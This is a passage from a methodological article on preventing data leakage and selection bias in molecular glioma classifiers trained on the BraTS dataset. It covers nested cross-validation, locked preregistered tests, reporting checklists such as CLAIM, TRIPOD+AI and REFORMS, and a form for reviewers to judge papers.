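All these measures protect cases that the organisers have kept back, but most published work on BraTS uses the public training cases. This gap affects molecular classifiers most. Saeed, Chen, Qureshi, Abdelaziz and their colleagues all scored their MGMT classifiers on public patients, so no submission limit applied and no organiser ran their code. The only marker in the 2021 competition was MGMT, so there was no hidden test for IDH mutation or 1p/19q codeletion. None of the 12 tasks in the BraTS proposal for 2025 involves predicting any of the three markers.

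Organisers can close this gap completely by never releasing the training cases. Physics World's *Crowdsourced AI challenge aims to improve mammography accuracy* describes a breast cancer screening competition in which 126 teams sent their programs to the organisers, who trained and tested them behind a firewall. Under such rules, nobody can tune a classifier on the patients' data without the organisers' knowledge. But researchers also cannot look at a scan, find a wrong label or use the data for a new question, and the organisers have to supply the computing power for training.

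It is too late to do this with the existing BraTS patients, because thousands of people may already have the labels. The organisers could instead set up a permanent test for molecular classifiers, using hidden patients with known laboratory results. Teams would submit containers, and the organisers would record every attempt and return only a yes or no. The 2025 proposal already provides for continued evaluation of glioma segmentation after the conference, so part of the necessary system exists. Finding enough patients would be harder, because the number needed to detect a weak signal rises with each attempt the organisers allow.

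## What authors, reviewers and journals can ask for

Until organisers set up a permanent test for molecular classifiers, readers have to judge most results on BraTS patients from the paper alone. Authors can make this much easier by publishing information they already have.

### One row per patient

The most useful addition to a paper would be a table with one row for each patient. Each row would give the patient's BraTS name and archive name, source collection, group (training, tuning or test), laboratory label and the program's prediction. An MGMT study on the public cases would need at most 585 rows, plus one for each outside patient.

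With this table, readers could check whether any patient is in two groups or in another dataset. They could also recalculate the AUC, overall and within each hospital, and see whether it was calculated over patients or slices. In a segmentation paper, the table would list each patient's Dice scores instead of the prediction. Readers could then compare two programs patient by patient, which they cannot do from averages.

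Authors still have to state the BraTS edition they used, the number of configurations they tried and the data behind any earlier component, such as the model that produced the masks. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) also asks for permanent identifiers for the data and code, and a script that reproduces every result. It asks authors to count individuals separately from rows of data, which in BraTS would show how many cases are repeat scans.

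Every main score needs a confidence interval, and bootstrapping is a simple way to get one. From 117 test patients, the author draws 117 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the AUC. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the AUCs form the interval. Drawing slices instead of patients would make the interval too narrow.

Papers also need a simple baseline, such as age or tumour volume for a molecular classifier and nnU-Net for segmentation. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a baseline can look weak only because the authors tuned it less carefully than their own method.

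### Nested cross-validation

To avoid the inflation that comes from reporting the best of many configurations, nested cross-validation chooses a configuration on one set of patients and scores it on another. With 20 configurations and the 585 labelled MGMT patients, it works like this:

1. Divide the patients into five outer groups of 117 and set one group aside.
2. Divide the other 468 patients into five inner groups. Cross-validate all 20 configurations on these groups and choose the one with the highest average AUC.
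3. Retrain the chosen configuration on all 468 patients and score it once on the 117.
4. Repeat the process for each of the other outer groups, making a fresh choice each time.
5. Average the five outer scores.

If all 20 configurations predicted no better than chance and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.54 in ordinary cross-validation. Nested cross-validation would give about 0.50, because it scores the chosen configuration on patients who were not used to choose it.

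The selected configuration may differ between rounds, so the result describes the whole procedure rather than one network. To get a final model, the author repeats the inner selection on all 585 patients. Feature selection, class balancing, early stopping and the training of any segmentation model that supplies the masks must all be done without the outer group.

Nested cross-validation needs 505 training runs here, compared with 100 for ordinary cross-validation. For the 1,380 configurations that Oulia and colleagues tried, it would need about 34,500 runs. Testing on a single held-out group, as they did, took far less computation, but nested cross-validation would score all 585 patients and roughly halve the margin of error.

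The nested procedure cannot correct for choices the author made before starting it. If the author picked a network because earlier papers reported good BraTS results with it, the outer patients have already influenced that choice. An author who runs the procedure several times and reports the best result brings back the original problem. The procedure also does not detect a link between marker and hospital, because every group includes patients from the same hospitals.

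### Preregistration and a locked final analysis

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before seeing the results. For an MGMT study, the plan would list the patients, the reasons for excluding any of them, the search procedure, the main measure and the result that would count as success. Authors may depart from the plan, but they have to say so. For example, Collins, Moons and colleagues put the protocol for their reporting guideline online in 2021, and *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) reports one departure from it, an extra meeting with patients and members of the public.

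A preregistered plan is less convincing when the labels are already public, because anyone can download the BraTS labels, run an analysis and then register it as if it were new. Preregistration therefore works best for a final test on patients whose labels the authors do not have.

For that test, the authors lock everything that could affect the score, including the network's weights, the image preparation, the cut-off and the scoring script. They publish a hash of these files, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The outside hospital then runs the program once, and the authors report the result whatever it is.

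The plan also has to cover technical failures. A rerun is reasonable if the program crashes or reads the scans upside down, because the hospital can spot either problem without looking at the labels, but not if the AUC is merely disappointing. If the authors expect to adjust the cut-off for each hospital, they should specify how and on which patients. The IDH classifier that Christodoulou and colleagues tested in Missouri, for example, needed a new cut-off there.

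### What three checklists require

Many journals already use reporting checklists, and three are relevant to BraTS. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) presents the current version of CLAIM, which has 44 items. TRIPOD+AI has 27 main items and covers clinical prediction models. REFORMS has 32 items and applies to any field that uses a model's performance as scientific evidence.

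| | CLAIM | TRIPOD+AI | REFORMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | State whether the split is by patient, series or image | No item names leakage, but the glossary rules out shared participants | Show that test data did not influence training, deal with duplicates and related samples, and justify every input |
| Reused data | Name the sources, and use established splits for open data | Describe the source and dates of each dataset | Identify the dataset with a link or permanent identifier |
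| External testing | Describe it, or justify its absence | Describe how the evaluation data differ from the development data | Give evidence that the claim holds elsewhere |
| Plan | Give any trial registration and say where the protocol is | Say where the protocol and registration are, or that there are none | No item |

REFORMS covers leakage most fully. It builds on *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), which points out that earlier checklists did not deal with leakage. That paper proposes a "model info sheet" in which authors argue that each known type of leakage is absent. The REFORMS item on inputs would catch an IDH classifier that uses tumour grade.

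An author could satisfy all three checklists without testing on any outside patients. CLAIM accepts a justification instead, and Kapoor and colleagues allow theoretical arguments as well as tests. None of the checklists has an item on how many earlier studies used the same test patients. Full answers to some items would at least show how many attempts a study made, because Tejani and colleagues ask which settings the authors varied and over what range, and Kapoor and colleagues ask for a description of every model trained.

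The CLAIM advice to use established splits makes scores comparable, but it also encourages every group to select methods on the same test patients. An author can use the established split to compare methods, and then test the program on patients from outside the dataset to support any claim about how well it works.

CLAIM does not formally cover radiomics, so TRIPOD+AI suits many molecular classifiers better. Tejani and colleagues also discourage the word "validation" because it can mean either tuning a model or testing it. In their terms, the BraTS validation cases are tuning data.

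A checklist can miss an error even when authors answer it truthfully. The UT Southwestern group, for example, could have stated in good faith that it split its data by patient.

### Whether authors comply

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combines earlier assessments of 421 studies, all of which used the 2020 version of the checklist. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it. More than half the studies omitted measures of uncertainty, such as confidence intervals, and most also omitted the intended sample size, the registration number and the location of the protocol.

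Assessors marked the item on the level at which data were split as "not applicable" in at least half the papers. This is odd, because any study with separate training and test data has to split them at some level. The item is more useful than most for detecting leakage, so journals should not accept "not applicable" without an explanation.

Compliance was higher in papers published after CLAIM appeared in 2020, but it has not risen since. The increase is weak evidence that the checklist helped, because reporting may have been improving anyway and the raw number of reported items did not differ significantly between the two periods.

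Authors' own statements about compliance are not very reliable. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* found that only 12 of 118 eligible papers included a completed CLAIM checklist, while 70 mentioned following it without proof. When the reviewers compared the checklists with the papers, 81% of the claims were valid on average.

Studies of glioma markers have the same gaps in reporting. Doniselli and colleagues found that 26 MGMT studies met between 31% and 68% of the applicable items in the older TRIPOD checklist. Only seven explained their sample size. Judging by their openness scores, none earned a point for publishing its code.

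In *Systematic Literature Review of Machine Learning Algorithms Using Pretherapy Radiologic Imaging*, Lost, Verma and colleagues (2023) reviewed 85 studies that predicted molecular markers in glioma. They rated the analysis in every study as being at high risk of bias, and only 18 of the 95 prediction methods had accuracy reported for outside patients. Surprisingly, the average AUC for MGMT was higher in the three studies with outside tests (0.89) than in those without (about 0.8). Three studies are too few to suggest that classifiers improve at new hospitals. Authors may also be more likely to publish outside tests that went well, and locking and registering the tests would help to prevent this selective publication.

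The best sign that a checklist can change behaviour comes from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with code and data. In 2019 the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended sharing both, and the figure rose to over 75%, though other influences may have contributed.

Journals should ask for the code and the patient table before they accept a paper. Shared code does not guarantee a reproducible result, but it is much more useful than a promise to share later. Kapoor and colleagues describe a journal issue whose editors spent 13 months trying to rerun the analyses in 12 papers and succeeded with seven. In 1,792 biomedical papers, researchers offered data on request, but they provided none for 1,669 of them.

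These studies measure what authors report, not whether their results are reliable. Researchers could test reliability by running well-reported and poorly reported classifiers on the same outside patients.

### Keeping a record of how researchers use a dataset

Researchers have proposed several ways to record how a dataset is used across many papers.

Version identifiers show which release a study used. In BraTS, they would distinguish the 2021 masks from the relabelled 2023 ones. Researchers can already trace many of the patients through the archive's crosswalk.

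**Data citation** means citing a dataset by its identifier, as one would cite a paper. It makes studies that use the dataset easier to find, but it gives only a rough count of attempts, because some authors cite data they never analyse and others analyse data but never publish. Counts also depend on the index searched. In February 2024, Tejani and colleagues found 275 articles citing the original CLAIM guideline in PubMed and 608 citations in Google Scholar.

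**Public logs of analyses** would record each attempt before its result is known, so failed attempts would be included too. Some corrections for repeated testing, such as α-investing, need such a log. No such public log appears to exist for the BraTS training cases, and a log would rely on researchers' honesty, since they can analyse downloaded data without telling anyone.

**Living reviews** collect what researchers learn about a dataset after its release. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues have built one for medical imaging, with a public demonstration. It links datasets to later findings, such as new annotations or shortcuts a network could exploit. New users can learn about known flaws from it, but it cannot show how many attempts went unpublished.

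Such a review could include the kind of information that Vangala and colleagues produced. Along with their audit of Kaggle collections, they announced the release of lists of duplicated files, patient identifiers and cleaned splits. Their audit also shows that documentation is not enough if researchers overlook it. The Nickparvar collection's description names SARTAJ as one of its sources, yet researchers still use the two as if they were independent.

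### Objections and replies

Small research groups may object that these checks take too much time, especially as health researchers already have more than 500 reporting checklists to choose from. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the burden but call their checklist a product of "painful necessity", because errors keep recurring across fields. They also let authors and reviewers decide which items are relevant. The most useful steps for BraTS take little work. The scoring code already handles every patient's name and prediction, so saving them takes only a few extra lines. A research group without the resources for nested cross-validation can try fewer configurations or hold out one set of patients for testing.

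It is harder to find outside patients with molecular labels. But 53 of the 102 data sources that Lost and colleagues counted were single hospitals, so the patients often exist even if the hospitals cannot share their scans. Two hospitals could exchange programs instead of scans. If half of the 165 patients in an average study had methylated tumours, the margin of error for the AUC would be about 0.09, which is small enough to distinguish a moderately useful classifier from guessing. Authors with no partner can train without one of the BraTS source hospitals and test on its patients. If they cannot do this either, they can still publish, but they should limit their claim to the patients they studied.

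Some researchers worry that strict rules would discourage exploration. Many useful ideas come from looking at data without a fixed hypothesis, and Kapoor and colleagues cite work that defends this approach as long as authors say they used it. The study by Oulia and colleagues is a good example. They reported how many configurations they tried and kept a test group, so readers can see how far the best score fell. Reviewers should accept such work as exploration and ask for a locked test only when authors claim that a classifier is ready for patients.

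### A form for judging a paper

If an answer is missing, the problem in the last column could still explain the score, but the result is not necessarily wrong.

| Question | A good answer | Problem it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients did the study use? | Edition, release and a list of archive names | Hidden overlap between datasets |
| Did the authors check every dataset for shared patients? | Number found and removed, including patients behind masks and starting weights | Error in the split |
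| Which patients did the code score? | A saved list with no training patients | Error in the code, or a split by slice |
| Did every step that uses labels exclude the test patients? | Feature selection, balancing and tuning within the training group | Data leakage |
| How many configurations did the authors try? | A full count, with nested cross-validation or an untouched test group | Selection among many attempts |
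| How precise is the score? | A confidence interval based on patients | Chance, or too few patients |
| Is the comparison fair? | The same cases, the same version of Dice and a well-tuned baseline | A gain that comes from the measure or a weak rival |
| What can a simple model achieve? | Scores for the commonest class, age, and tumour size and location | Little or no added signal in the images |
| Does the classifier work within each hospital? | A separate AUC for each large source | A link between marker and hospital |
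| Does an MGMT classifier work without help from IDH? | A separate AUC for tumours without an IDH mutation | Recognition of tumour type instead of methylation |
| Did a locked program work on outside patients? | One planned test, reported whatever the result | Different patient population, or selection on familiar patients |
| Can others repeat the scoring? | Public code and one prediction per patient | Errors that the authors missed |
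| Has anyone corrected the paper? | A check of the journal's page and the group's later work | Errors found after publication |
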